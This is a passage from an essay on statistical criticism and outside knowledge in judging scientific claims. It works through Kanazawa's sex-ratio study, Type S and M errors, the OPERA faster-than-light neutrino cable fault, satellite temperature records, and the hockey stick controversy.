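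The same arithmetic makes a hidden common cause a serious objection when the association is small. In *Does Tylenol Cause Autism?*, a post to a statisticians' mailing list, Schield (2025) asked why nobody in that debate was mentioning Cornfield's conditions. They are easy to apply to the antidepressant study that Greenland criticised, in which autism diagnoses were about 1.6 times as frequent among exposed children. To explain that difference, a confounder would have to be at least 1.6 times as common among mothers who took the drugs, and depression is obviously far more common than that. It would also have to make an autism diagnosis in the child at least 1.6 times as likely. To find out whether depression does that, a critic would need research on depressed mothers who took no antidepressants.

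## Criticism that needs usual effect sizes, instruments and causes

A critic who doesn't know how large effects usually are, what an instrument records or how a cause could work may accept a false result because the statistics are in order.

### Do beautiful parents have more daughters?

In 2007 the evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa reported that attractive people are more likely to have daughters. He used an American survey in which young people's looks were rated from 1 to 5, and analyzed the 2,972 who later had at least one child. Among people with the top rating, 56% of first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.015.

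The titles of the paper and a companion paper on engineers' sons and nurses' daughters surprised Gelman (2007), because the sex ratio hardly varied in the birth data he knew. When he looked into them, he found that one had adjusted for a variable that came between the cause and the effect, and the other had reported only one of several possible comparisons. A critic who knew nothing about births could have objected to the selective comparison, but would have had less reason to look for it.

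Gelman and the sociologist David Weakliem published a fuller critique in 2009 that reviewed how much the sex ratio varies. Gelman and Carlin repeat its figures in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). Race, parents' age, birth order, the mother's weight and the season shift the share of girls by amounts ranging from less than 0.3 to about 2 percentage points. Poverty and famine may shift it by 3, though the Amsterdam births that Cramer and Lumey counted suggest that this is too high for famine. For the claimed effect to be real, parents' looks would have to affect the sex ratio more than famine does. The ratings of looks were also subjective and noisy, which would dilute any real difference, so Gelman and Carlin expect the true figure to be well under 1 point.

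Evolutionary theory doesn't help much here. Kanazawa argued that beauty is more useful to daughters than to sons. Gelman replies in *Statistical challenges in estimating small effects* that people also tend to see beauty in members of wealthy, dominant groups, and that power may be more useful to sons. The same slides show that the data are compatible with effects from −4 to +13.3 points, presumably based on an analysis that used all five grades of attractiveness. The result isn't statistically significant in that analysis.

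### Errors of sign and magnitude

Suppose the 8-point comparison was the only one anybody made. With a standard error of 3.3, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 × 3.3 = 6.5 points from zero. Gelman and Carlin ask what the significant results of such a study would look like if the true difference were as small as birth records suggest.

They define two kinds of error in significant estimates. A Type S (sign) error is an estimate that points in the wrong direction, and a Type M (magnitude) error is an estimate of the wrong size. They measure Type M error by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

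If the true difference is D and the standard error is s, the chance of a significant result in the right direction is

1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s),

and the chance of one in the wrong direction is

Φ(−1.96 − D/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve falls below z. For Kanazawa's study this gives:

| True difference (points) | Significant, right direction | Significant, wrong direction | Share of significant results with wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
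|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 46% | 77 |
| 0.3 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 40% | 25 |
| 1.0 | 4.9% | 1.2% | 19% | 8 |

If the true difference is 0.1 points, a significant result will be in the wrong direction nearly half the time. It will also be at least 65 times too large, because a difference smaller than 6.5 points isn't significant.

Nobody could learn this from the paper's own numbers. A critic who takes Kanazawa's 8 points as the true difference will calculate that the study had a 68% chance of a significant result and almost no chance of getting the sign wrong, which would make the design seem adequate. The formulas are content-neutral, but knowing to use 0.1 instead of 8 requires knowledge of demography.

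Gelman and Carlin also work out how large a study would have to be. They want a standard error of at most 0.05 points to detect a difference of 0.1 points. With n parents in each group, the standard error is about 0.5 × √(2/n), and they conclude that n must exceed 500,000. But that n gives a standard error of 0.1 points, and by their formula, the study needs 2 million parents in each group. Anyone can catch this error with a calculator, and correcting it strengthens their case.

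Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says that he wouldn't typically use these tools himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by whether they are significant. This surprised the psychologist Daniël Lakens (2025), who points out in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* that the original paper recommends the calculations quite forcefully, both before and after a study.

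But someone who ignores significance still needs the same outside knowledge. Suppose a reader starts with a prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Bayes' theorem then multiplies Kanazawa's estimate by

0.3² / (0.3² + 3.3²) = 0.008,

which reduces it from 8 points to 0.07. The reader should now think there is a 59% chance that beautiful parents have more daughters at all, up from 50%.

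If the true difference here is 0.1 points, an estimate that isn't significant has the wrong sign 49% of the time, so discarding it does little harm. In a letter to American Scientist (2009), a reader complained that statisticians do harm when they discard differences that fall short of significance. That worry is reasonable for someone who has to choose between two options and has no other information.

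Useful priors can come from ordinary sources. In 2013 three psychologists reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between parts of the menstrual cycle. Gelman and Carlin noted that Barack Obama's support in the polls had moved by only 7 points during the 2012 campaign, and they took 2 points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a statistically significant result from such a study would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and would be nearly ten times too large on average. Another study estimated that a policy in China had shortened lives by 5.5 years through air pollution. Gelman and Carlin compared this with heavy smoking, which shortens life by about 8 years.

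An outsider can look up all these figures, but judging whether they are the right comparison is harder. Gelman and Carlin acknowledge that large swings within the menstrual cycle could cancel out across all women and leave the polls steady. They think this very unlikely because other research shows that people's political preferences are stable.

### Neutrinos that arrived early

Particle physicists demand much smaller p-values than psychologists do. They usually claim a discovery only at five sigma, which means that without a new effect, chance would produce a result at least that extreme about three times in ten million. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes this threshold as a convention based on experience. With so many physicists inspecting so many graphs, several four-sigma flukes were likely to turn up every year.

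Even at five sigma, the meaning of a result depends on how large an effect the rival theory predicts. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, gives the example of a detector that is expected to count one event if there is no new particle and ten if there is. It counts ten, which is above five sigma and matches the prediction for a new particle. Now suppose the detector runs for ten times as long, so that the predictions are 10 and 100, and it counts 31. This is again above five sigma, with almost the same p-value, but 31 is so far below 100 that this count is about a hundred million times more likely if there is no new particle.

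In September 2011 a result of about six sigma appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending a beam of them 730 km through the Earth's crust to OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, according to CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011). The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds. The systematic uncertainty, which covers errors that push every measurement the same way, was 7.4. The usual way to combine them gives

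√(6.9² + 7.4²) = 10.1,

so the result was six standard errors from zero. Chance would do that about once in a billion times. An American experiment, MINOS, had earlier found neutrinos a little too fast as well, by 1.8 standard errors. Someone who went by the numbers alone might have counted that as support.

Most physicists expected a mistake. The OPERA team declined to interpret the result and invited others to scrutinise it. Once the matter was settled, CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said in CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* that the outcome was "what we all expected deep down".

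One reason was a star that exploded in a neighbouring galaxy about 168,000 light years away. Its neutrinos reached the Earth in 1987, a few hours before its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But they had less than a thousandth of the energy of the neutrinos from CERN, so a defender of the result could suppose that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light.

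A week after OPERA announced that it had measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, Cohen and Glashow (2011) tested the claim in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*. They calculated that such a neutrino would emit electron-positron pairs, losing about three quarters of its energy each time. After 730 km, hardly any neutrinos would have more than 12.5 gigaelectronvolts left, yet OPERA had observed neutrinos with more. If the rest of physics still holds when neutrinos travel faster than light, this refutes the claim without any knowledge of what had gone wrong in the experiment.

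Lyons calls the reasoning behind such disbelief a "subconscious Bayes' factor". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in a hundred timing experiments this intricate has an unnoticed fault of about the right size, and that the chance of neutrinos outrunning light is one in a million. Either would make the neutrinos appear early, so the data leave the odds at 10,000 to 1 in favour of a fault. The tiny p-value doesn't change those odds, because it is evidence only against chance, which nobody was proposing as the explanation. Another 15,000 neutrinos wouldn't change them either, because they would appear early in both cases.

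### The cable

OPERA's underground clock received its time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface through 8.3 km of optical fibre. The team describes a timing error in the corrected version of its paper, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*. In 2006 and 2007, the team measured the fibre delay as about 40,996 nanoseconds and allowed for it in their calculations. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. By mid-February they had traced the difference to an improperly connected optical cable. Too little light was getting through, so the electronics took longer to register each pulse. This made the clock run late, so the recorded neutrino arrival times were too early.

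The team also found an oscillator that ran slightly fast, which had made the neutrinos look slower. With the corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, less than either the statistical or the systematic uncertainty.

The neutrino data did not reveal the fault. The team had compared day with night, and summer with spring and autumn, and found no clear difference, as one would expect if the cable was loose the whole time. In November 2011 they repeated the measurement with very short pulses. This ruled out an error in matching arrivals to departures, but the result stayed the same because the timing signal still came through the bad connection. The team could date the fault only by using cosmic-ray muons, some of which pass through both OPERA and LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. The time between the two detectors' signals jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December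 2011, when the team reconnected the cable.

In March 2012 ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment, reported seven neutrinos that had travelled at the speed of light. These seven were stronger evidence on this question than OPERA's 15,000 because ICARUS had its own timing system. OPERA then repeated its measurement with better timing, and *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) gives an arrival time that differs from light's by 0.6 nanoseconds, with a systematic uncertainty of 3 nanoseconds.

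Lyons would set the threshold according to the claim. He suggests three sigma for the production of single top quarks, which the accepted theory predicts, five for the Higgs boson and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. But a higher threshold protects mainly against chance, and with enough data an error caused by a loose cable could exceed eight sigma too. Lyons also mentions a test from the physicist Bob Cousins that seems more useful. The critic calculates how much larger the systematic uncertainty would have to be to bring the result down to five sigma, and asks whether an error of that size is plausible. For OPERA, a systematic uncertainty of 10 nanoseconds instead of 7.4 would have been enough. The calculation is quick, but judging whether 10 is plausible requires knowledge of the timing system.

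### What a measure measures

Psychologists often can't assume agreement about what a test is supposed to measure, as physicists could with OPERA's clock. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, is the classic account of this problem. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers suppose people have but can't observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is named after.

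Nobody can hold a questionnaire score up against the anxiety itself. Cronbach and Meehl therefore proposed checking it against a network of predictions. If anxiety rises before an operation and falls after a sedative, the scores should do the same. When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly. An outsider can see the failure, but to decide what to blame one has to know how much other evidence supports the theory and the test. (The same difficulty arises with tests of AI models.)

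It also arises with Kanazawa's ratings. If interviewers tended to give high marks to people from wealthy groups, as Gelman suggests, the ratings partly measured status, and recalculating the 56% and the 48% would not reveal this.

### Satellites that were falling

Since the late 1970s, weather satellites have carried instruments that pick up microwaves from oxygen in the air, and researchers infer temperature from the strength of those microwaves. Roy Spencer and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville used the readings to build a temperature record for the lower troposphere, the bottom few kilometres of the atmosphere. It showed a slight cooling while thermometers on the ground showed warming. The mismatch led some politicians to doubt global warming, according to Physics World's *Global warming confirmed from space* (1998).

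In 1998 Wentz and Schabel showed in *Effects of orbital decay on satellite-derived lower-tropospheric temperature trends* that the satellites' loss of height had biased the temperature record. Even at the satellites' altitude there is enough air to slow them, especially when the Sun is active and the upper atmosphere becomes denser. They fell about 1.2 km a year on average, according to Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate*.

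The loss of height mattered because of how Spencer and Christy isolated the lowest layer. The instrument scans from side to side. Its outer views cross the atmosphere at a slant, so more of their signal comes from higher up than in the inner views. Spencer and Christy took four times the average of the inner views and subtracted three times the average of the outer ones, which removed most of the influence of the upper air. As a satellite sinks, its outer views become less slanted and pick up more from the warmer air below. If that raises the outer average by 0.1 degrees and leaves the inner one alone, the calculated temperature falls by 0.3 degrees. (The inner views shift too, but less.)

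| Record | Trend (°C per decade) |
|---|---|
| Satellites, before the correction | −0.05 |
| Satellites, after Wentz and Schabel's correction | +0.07 |
| Satellites, by Christy's reply | −0.01 |
| Thermometers at the surface | +0.13 |

A false cooling of 0.12 degrees per decade looks just like a real one, so no test on the temperature series alone would have identified the cause. Anyone could see that the satellites and the thermometers disagreed, but this didn't prove that either record was wrong, because they measured different parts of the atmosphere, which can warm at different rates over two decades. Since the satellites fell fastest when the Sun was active, a critic who searched the series for patterns might have concluded that an active Sun cools the air. Only someone who knew how the instrument scanned the atmosphere and how the formula magnified small changes in the angle would have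 had reason to suspect the orbits.

Christy agreed that the effect was real but said that three other factors offset it. He had not yet published the calculation, and outsiders had little chance of judging it. Wentz and Schabel had identified the effect correctly, but the size of the total correction depended on what else might be wrong with the satellites, and working that out took years. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found another error, in the correction for changes in the time of day at which the satellites passed overhead. Spencer and Christy accepted the finding, and their warming trend rose by about 0.035 degrees per decade.

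### Does a cause need a mechanism?

In 2001 the physician Leonard Leibovici published a randomised trial of prayer in the British Medical Journal. The 3,393 patients had suffered from blood infections between 1990 and 1996. In 2000 Leibovici divided them randomly into two groups, and someone said a prayer for one of the groups. Although the prayer came several years after their infections, hospital records showed that these patients had gone home sooner (p = 0.01) and had shorter fevers (p = 0.04) than the others.

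Random assignment deals with confounding, and both p-values are below the usual threshold. Leibovici later explained that he wanted to know whether readers would believe a study that looked correct but contradicted their whole picture of the physical world.

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson offer a principled reason not to believe the prayer trial's result. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), they argue that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence both that the effect is more or less common when the cause is present (difference-making) and that a mechanism links the cause to the effect. No mechanism is plausible in the prayer trial, because the patients had recovered before the prayer took place.

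Russo and Williamson argue that comparisons between groups and evidence of a mechanism each make up for a weakness in the other. A difference between groups may come from a confounder, and evidence of a mechanism makes that less likely. A real mechanism may have little overall effect, or its benefit may be outweighed by harm from another effect of the same treatment, and only a comparison of groups will show that. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a later trial of two of them with about 1,500 patients, 63 people died on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

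The main objection is that doctors have rightly accepted many causes before anyone knew how they worked. In 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General judged that smoking causes lung cancer in men, when nobody could say which chemicals in smoke damage which genes. Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. They add that tobacco tar had already produced tumours on the skin of mice.

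The reply makes the thesis more plausible but also less demanding. A tenfold difference in risk that survives every attempt to explain it away is fairly good evidence that some mechanism exists. If that is enough, the second requirement adds little. A claim that has no known mechanism also differs from one that conflicts with mechanisms we already understand. Nobody knew how aspirin relieved pain until the 1970s, and that was no reason to doubt that it did. Prayer that works backwards in time is much less believable because it conflicts with so much of what we know. In such cases, knowledge of mechanisms seems to work mainly as a prior.

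### Semmelweis and the missing mechanism

Demanding a mechanism can also delay acceptance of a true finding. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, worked in the first, and midwives worked in the second. From 1841 to 1846, 9.9% of the mothers in the first clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with 3.9% in the second. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had the first clinic's staff wash their hands in chlorinated lime solution. In 1848, 45 of the clinic's 3,556 mothers died, or 1.3%. At the old rate, about 350 would have died.

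Semmelweis thought the doctors were carrying particles from the corpses on their hands. Many colleagues could not see how an invisible trace of matter could kill a healthy woman, and the idea didn't fit their belief that the fever had many causes, including bad air. Lister's work on antiseptics in the 1860s and Pasteur's on bacteria finally gave doctors an explanation they could accept. The missing mechanism was one cause of the delay, but Semmelweis also contributed to it because he didn't publish a full account until 1861 and called some of his opponents murderers.

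Semmelweis's colleagues had some reason to doubt his explanation, since women also caught the fever in places where nobody dissected corpses. But the fall in deaths was a good reason to wash one's hands whether or not he was right about the particles. Russo and Williamson's thesis concerns when a causal claim is established. It doesn't imply that doctors should wait until then to act, especially when the remedy is as simple as washing their hands in chlorinated lime.

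### When insiders' priors are wrong

Like Vienna's doctors, geologists were experts who held on to a mistake because the correct view seemed implausible to them. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, argued from 1912 onwards that the continents had moved, because their coastlines, rocks and fossils matched across oceans. Most geologists rejected this, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak. Jeffreys was right about the forces, and Wegener also greatly overestimated the speed, thinking that Greenland was moving by metres a year. But the continents do move, and most geologists accepted this in the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor. Someone trained to think of continents as fixed might never have taken the matching fossils as seriously as Wegener did.

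Expectations about effect sizes can also make errors harder to notice. Gelman and Carlin warn that published effects tend to be too large, because significant results are easier to publish and, in a noisy study, only an exaggerated estimate will be significant. A researcher who learns from that literature which effect sizes are normal will find the next exaggerated estimate normal too. An outsider who compares it with a familiar effect, such as that of heavy smoking, may be quicker to see that it is absurd.

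Outsiders may also question a convention that insiders no longer examine. Statisticians doubt that the five-sigma rule makes sense, because the usual probability curves are rarely accurate so far from the centre. Lyons, a particle physicist, concedes that they may well be right and says it would be worth checking whether five-sigma claims turn out false less often than four-sigma claims.

But outsiders have priors from the fields they know. Gelman (2011) thinks such priors misled Daryl Bem, who ran experiments on extrasensory perception after a successful career studying large effects. Bem's methods had always worked, so he had no reason to suspect that they would fail on tiny effects. A critic can make the same mistake when judging a study.

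An outsider who hears that a result is implausible can at least ask why. For the neutrinos, physicists could point to an exploding star and to a calculation that other physicists could check. Semmelweis's opponents had much less support for their objections, and a visitor to Vienna who knew no medicine could have learned that by asking them.

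## From a real flaw to a false conclusion

A critic who has found a real flaw in a study still has to decide how much less to believe its conclusion. Chris Hallquist, a blogger who studied philosophy, began to think about this in a graduate class on bad reasoning in scientific papers. The professor knew her statistics, and the mistakes she found were real. She was also convinced that mobile phones cause cancer, a claim with very little evidence behind it. When a study contradicted her views, she looked for flaws in it and often found some.

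Hallquist points out that nearly all sciences use statistics but few scientists specialise in it. Someone who does specialise will therefore find mistakes in a great many papers, including many with true conclusions, so finding one is only weak evidence that the conclusion is false. Hallquist calls it the statistician's fallacy to treat a statistical mistake as enough reason to dismiss a finding. (By Hallquist's own admission, the suspicion that statisticians are especially prone to this comes from about three cases.)

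### What one mistake is worth

Suppose a critic can find a flaw in 50% of papers with true conclusions and in 80% of papers with false ones, and that a reader is 90% sure of a paper's conclusion. Of 1,000 such papers, 900 have true conclusions and 450 of those have a flaw. The other 100 have false conclusions and 80 of those have a flaw. The share of flawed papers with true conclusions is

450 / (450 + 80) = 85%,

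so finding the flaw should take the reader from 90% to about 85%.

The numbers are invented, but 50% is plausible, since Brown and Heathers found impossible averages in about half of the papers they could test. How far the reader's confidence should fall depends on how much more common the flaw is when the conclusion is false. A flaw that occurs in 5% of papers with true conclusions and 40% of papers with false ones would lower the reader's confidence in the conclusion from 90% to 53%. The calculation is content-neutral, but it requires two rates that depend on the field, and an outsider will rarely know them.

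Hallquist makes an exception for a new finding that experts don't yet know what to make of. Suppose a claim had a 10% chance of being true before anyone studied it. A single study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect then reports p < 0.05, which raises the probability to 64%. If the analysis turns out to be worthless, the reader has to return to 10%, because nothing else supported the claim. The probability shouldn't fall much below 10%, since a botched study is hardly evidence that the claim is false.

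In one of several objections, a reader of Hallquist's argued that if a field needs statistics to reach the truth, bad statistics must matter a great deal, and if it doesn't, the statistics are only for show. Another reader replied that someone who sees light coming through the window at four in the afternoon can conclude that it is sunny, and would still be right even if they got the formal calculation wrong. That seems a good answer for large effects that show up in many ways, but it is a poor one for something like the sex ratio of beautiful people's children, which nobody could see without statistics.

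A different reader worried that experts gain by overstating what their field can do, so their mistakes may all push in the same direction. If so, a long list of supporting papers is weaker evidence than it looks. But one commenter pointed out that someone who rejects ten studies for unrelated flaws has to believe that ten separate errors all produced the same false result, which is unlikely. A shared flaw is more serious because it could explain all ten results. For example, all ten studies might have used people from rich Western countries. Even then, the critic would have to think it more likely that the finding holds only for such people than that it holds for everyone.

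One of Hallquist's examples was an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi against the idea of general intelligence. Hallquist accused the essay of ignoring the strong correlations between different mental tests, but a reader pointed out that it has a section on them. Hallquist replied that the section didn't help, because nobody has found the many independent abilities that Shalizi's explanation assumes. By Hallquist's own argument, a mistake like this is only weak evidence against the rest of the post.

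### Flaws that would change a decision

The 50% and 80% figures combine mistakes of very different importance. Gwern Branwen's essay *How Should We Critique Research?* lists dozens of things that can be wrong with a study and proposes judging the importance of every criticism by how likely it is to change a decision based on the research.

By this standard, a correction that moves a p-value from 0.05 to 0.06 matters very little. Treating ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" as ordinary numbers is formally wrong, but it usually doesn't matter either. When Gwern has redone such analyses properly, the estimates have typically shifted a little and the conclusion has stayed the same. Fraud matters a great deal, because invented data doesn't improve any decision.

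The same flaw can invalidate one study and barely matter in another. If the people in an experiment know which treatment they got, they may try harder, which could explain a gain of a few points on a mental test but is much less likely to explain a big difference in survival between cancer patients. So a critic applying Gwern's criterion has to know how large a bias usually is and what people will do with the result. Gwern thinks one learns this mostly by watching findings hold up or fail over the years, and concedes that it is often unclear which decisions depend on a study.

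The opposite view is that errors deserve correction whatever their effect. Gelman (2017), in *[relevant cat picture]*, describes a journal editor and a board member who said they had no authority to correct errors in their own publication. Gelman says that in their place he would have resigned, or printed the correction and let the board fire him. The disputed passage was about what critics such as Gelman had implied about a whole field, and it is hard to think of a decision that depended on it.

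Both views seem right, for different people. A reader deciding what to believe can ignore a harmless error. An editor has reason to correct it, because the editor can't know who will use a number next or for what, and printing a correction takes little effort. The difficulty comes when a critic publicizes a harmless error, because, as Gwern notes, bringing up a flaw implies that it is worth discussing.

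A ranking of criticisms by Gelman, in *Learning from and responding to statistical criticism*, makes it easier to see what goes wrong in such cases. From roughly best to worst, it runs:

1. a thorough reassessment of the study
2. a narrow but precise correction
3. the identification of a potential problem
4. confusion
5. hack jobs

Gelman thinks nearly all of these criticisms have some value to the author, and says blinkered critics have pointed out important, fixable flaws in his papers. An outsider who finds an impossible average has made a narrow but precise correction. The statistician's fallacy is to present that correction as a thorough reassessment.

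Someone still has to find out whether the flaw matters, and Gelman notes that publication changes who is expected to do this. Before publication, if a reviewer raises a possible problem, the author must fix it or show that it is unimportant. After publication, people expect the critic to show that it is important. Gelman isn't sure either arrangement is appropriate, and would like journals to publish the reviews and attach later criticism to the article.

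### The hockey stick

In 1998 the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published an estimate of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the previous 600 years, which they soon extended to 1,000 years. Since nobody had thermometers for most of that time, they used proxies, which are natural records, such as tree rings, that vary with the climate. Their curve drifts down until about 1850 and then shoots up, like a hockey stick lying on its back. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reproduced it in 2001, and it became famous.

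Most of the proxies were tree-ring series. The team condensed them by principal component analysis, which replaces many series with a few weighted combinations. The first combination, PC1, captures as much of the variance as possible, so the series that vary most get the most weight. Researchers normally measure a series' variation around its average for the whole period, here 1400 to 1980, but Mann and colleagues measured it around the average for 1902 to 1980.

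To see why that matters, take a tree whose growth is 0 every year until 1901 and 1 every year from 1902. Its average over all 581 years is 0.14. Measured from there, the squared distances add up to

502 × 0.14² + 79 × 0.86² = 68.

Measured from the average for 1902 to 1980, which is 1, they add up to

502 × 1² + 79 × 0² = 502.

The tree now counts for seven times as much, while a tree with the same average in both periods counts for no more than before. The method therefore favours any series that turns up or down at the start of the twentieth century.

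Stephen McIntyre, who worked for a mineral exploration company, and Ross McKitrick, an economist, found this step in Mann's computer code. In *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (2005), they tested it on 10,000 sets of 70 random series that drifted from year to year as much as the real tree rings did but had no built-in trend. They called a PC1 a hockey stick if its average for 1902 to 1980 was at least one standard deviation away from its overall average. Mann's centring produced a hockey stick over 99% of the time, compared with 15.3% for conventional centring.

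This criticism easily passes the relabelling test, and it is correct. It shows that the method would find a hockey stick in noise, but not that the tree rings were noise. McIntyre and McKitrick's own figures suggest that they weren't. Mann's PC1 captured 38% of the variance in the real tree-ring data, whereas the same method typically captured 13% with random series and exceeded 23% only 1% of the time.

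Judging whether the trees' growth reflected temperature requires knowledge of trees. Of the 70 sites, 15 accounted for 93% of the variance in PC1. All 15 were high-altitude stands of bristlecone pine or its close relative, foxtail pine, and earlier research had suggested that extra carbon dioxide, not warmth, might be making such trees grow faster.

In *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”* (2005), the climate scientist Peter Huybers confirmed the bias with a separate program but found that the critics had exaggerated it. They had centred the series correctly without putting them on a common scale. That choice is defensible if series that vary more also contain more information about temperature. Huybers compared the trees with nearby thermometers, found no such relationship, and concluded that each series should start with equal variance.

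| Preparation of the tree-ring series | Hockey-stick index of PC1 | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| Mann and colleagues | 1.6 | 38% |
| McIntyre and McKitrick | 0.3 | 19% |
| Huybers | 0.8 | 17% |

McIntyre and McKitrick used the index, a distance measured in standard deviations, to define a hockey stick. Huybers also found that a simple average of the 70 series is nearly the same under all three preparations, and recommended using the simple average in future.

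McIntyre and McKitrick also objected to Mann's use of a score that measures how well a reconstruction matches thermometer readings from before 1902. Mann's score for the fifteenth century was 0.51. The critics calculated that noise could score as high as 0.59, and they concluded that 0.51 meant nothing. Huybers found that their program had left out a step that adjusts the noise to the scale of the temperatures. With that step included, the threshold fell back to about 0, where Mann had put it. So the critics had made a content-neutral mistake too. They wrote a reply, and *Reply to Huybers #1* (2005), on McIntyre's blog Climate Audit, complained of "disinformation" about a "MM reconstruction". That complaint was partly fair, since their 2005 paper had attacked Mann's evidence for the fifteenth century without offering a reconstruction of its own.

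### Two reports to Congress

By then the dispute was political. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Congressman Joe Barton opened an investigation into the three scientists in June 2005, and Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, called the investigation "misguided and illegitimate". Boehlert asked for a panel from the National Research Council instead. Barton's committee got a report from the statistician Edward Wegman and two colleagues, who worked unpaid, according to Climate Audit's *Wegman report released* (2006).

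Wegman's team agreed with McIntyre and McKitrick that the centring was wrong. The team also wrote that none of its members had "any real expertise in paleoclimate reconstruction". DeSmog's *Strange Falsifications in Wegman Report* (2011), a hostile critique, quotes that remark against them. They could judge the centring without that expertise, but not what difference the centring made.

On the day the report was due, The Wall Street Journal's *Hockey Stick Hokum* said there was "no reason to believe" that Mann or the graph was right. If the 1998 analysis had been the only evidence, Hallquist's exception would have applied and the editorial would have had a point. But by 2006 several other groups had published reconstructions with different methods and partly different data.

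Wegman told Congress that a wrong method with a correct answer is still bad science. That is reasonable as a judgment on a paper, but Congress also wanted to know about the climate. RealClimate's *The missing piece at the Wegman hearing* (2006) objected that the hearing had not addressed what the criticism implied for the reconstruction. RealClimate is a blog by climate scientists, including Mann, so it was not neutral, but it was right to raise this issue.

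The other panel had already answered it in June. According to the National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), Mann's method tends to bias the shape of the curve and is "not recommended". But the method does not seem to have unduly influenced the result, because reconstructions that avoid principal components look similar. The panel thought it more important that the curve before the sixteenth century depended heavily on trees from one region of the western United States. It also found that researchers in general had underestimated their uncertainties.

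The panel had high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in 400 years. It called it "plausible" that they were the warmest in 1,000 years. It had even less confidence that the 1990s were probably the warmest decade of the millennium and 1998 the warmest year. Someone who had believed all three claims should have become less sure of the last two. This had little effect on the case for human influence on the climate, which, as RealClimate (2006) pointed out, doesn't depend on the graph.

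Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann redid the original reconstruction with the centring corrected. The effect on the final curve is about 0.05°C, according to an IPCC passage quoted in Hot Topic's *Hit somebody! (The hockey song)*, compared with a warming of more than half a degree over the twentieth century. McIntyre and McKitrick had reported a much larger effect. The disagreement is mostly about how many components to keep. Correct centring moves the bristlecone pattern from the first component to the fourth, so it drops out if one keeps only two components instead of four or more. Statisticians have rules for choosing the number, but whether the pattern belongs in a temperature record again depends on what makes bristlecones grow.

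Two years later, Mann and others followed the panel's suggestions and used many more proxies. In *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (2008), recent warmth still stands out over at least 1,300 years, even without tree rings. The long, flat shaft of the hockey stick is less well supported than the blade. Some of the newer reconstructions the panel reviewed suggest that past temperatures varied about twice as much as people had thought, but the centring explains little of that difference.

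### Choosing what to check

Hallquist's professor found real flaws, but only in some papers. Suppose ten studies find that a minimum wage helps the economy and ten find that it hurts, and half the studies in each group have a disqualifying flaw. A critic who checks only the first group will be left with five studies that find a benefit and ten that find harm. All five criticisms are correct, but the evidence will wrongly appear to favor harm, when the sound studies are evenly split.

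Choosing the worst of several papers has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a flaw in one paper moved the reader from 90% to 85%. If the critic searched ten papers in support of the conclusion and mentioned only the one with a flaw, the reader should hardly move at all. Even if the conclusion is true, the chance of finding at least one flaw in ten papers is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%.

This is the multiple comparisons problem again, but now the critic runs many tests and reports one. One of Hallquist's readers saw the same problem in conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination. The official report is so long that it was bound to contain mistakes, and people who want to reject it can always cite some.

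In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2014) imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, he argues that nothing stays the same from one moment to the next, so the cow is no longer theirs. But he doesn't apply this argument to his own money, which he expects to get back after he puts it in the bank.

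Alexander's scientific version has a "Science Czar" who reviews research on the minimum wage. A team finds a benefit with p < 0.05, and the Czar reasonably asks for 0.01. When they achieve that, the Czar objects that the study was only correlational. They run a randomised trial on whole countries, and the Czar worries about unpublished trials. Then someone reports a nonsignificant trend towards harm in six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar declares the matter settled. Each objection was sound by itself, but the Czar revealed a bias by holding the restaurant study to a much lower standard.

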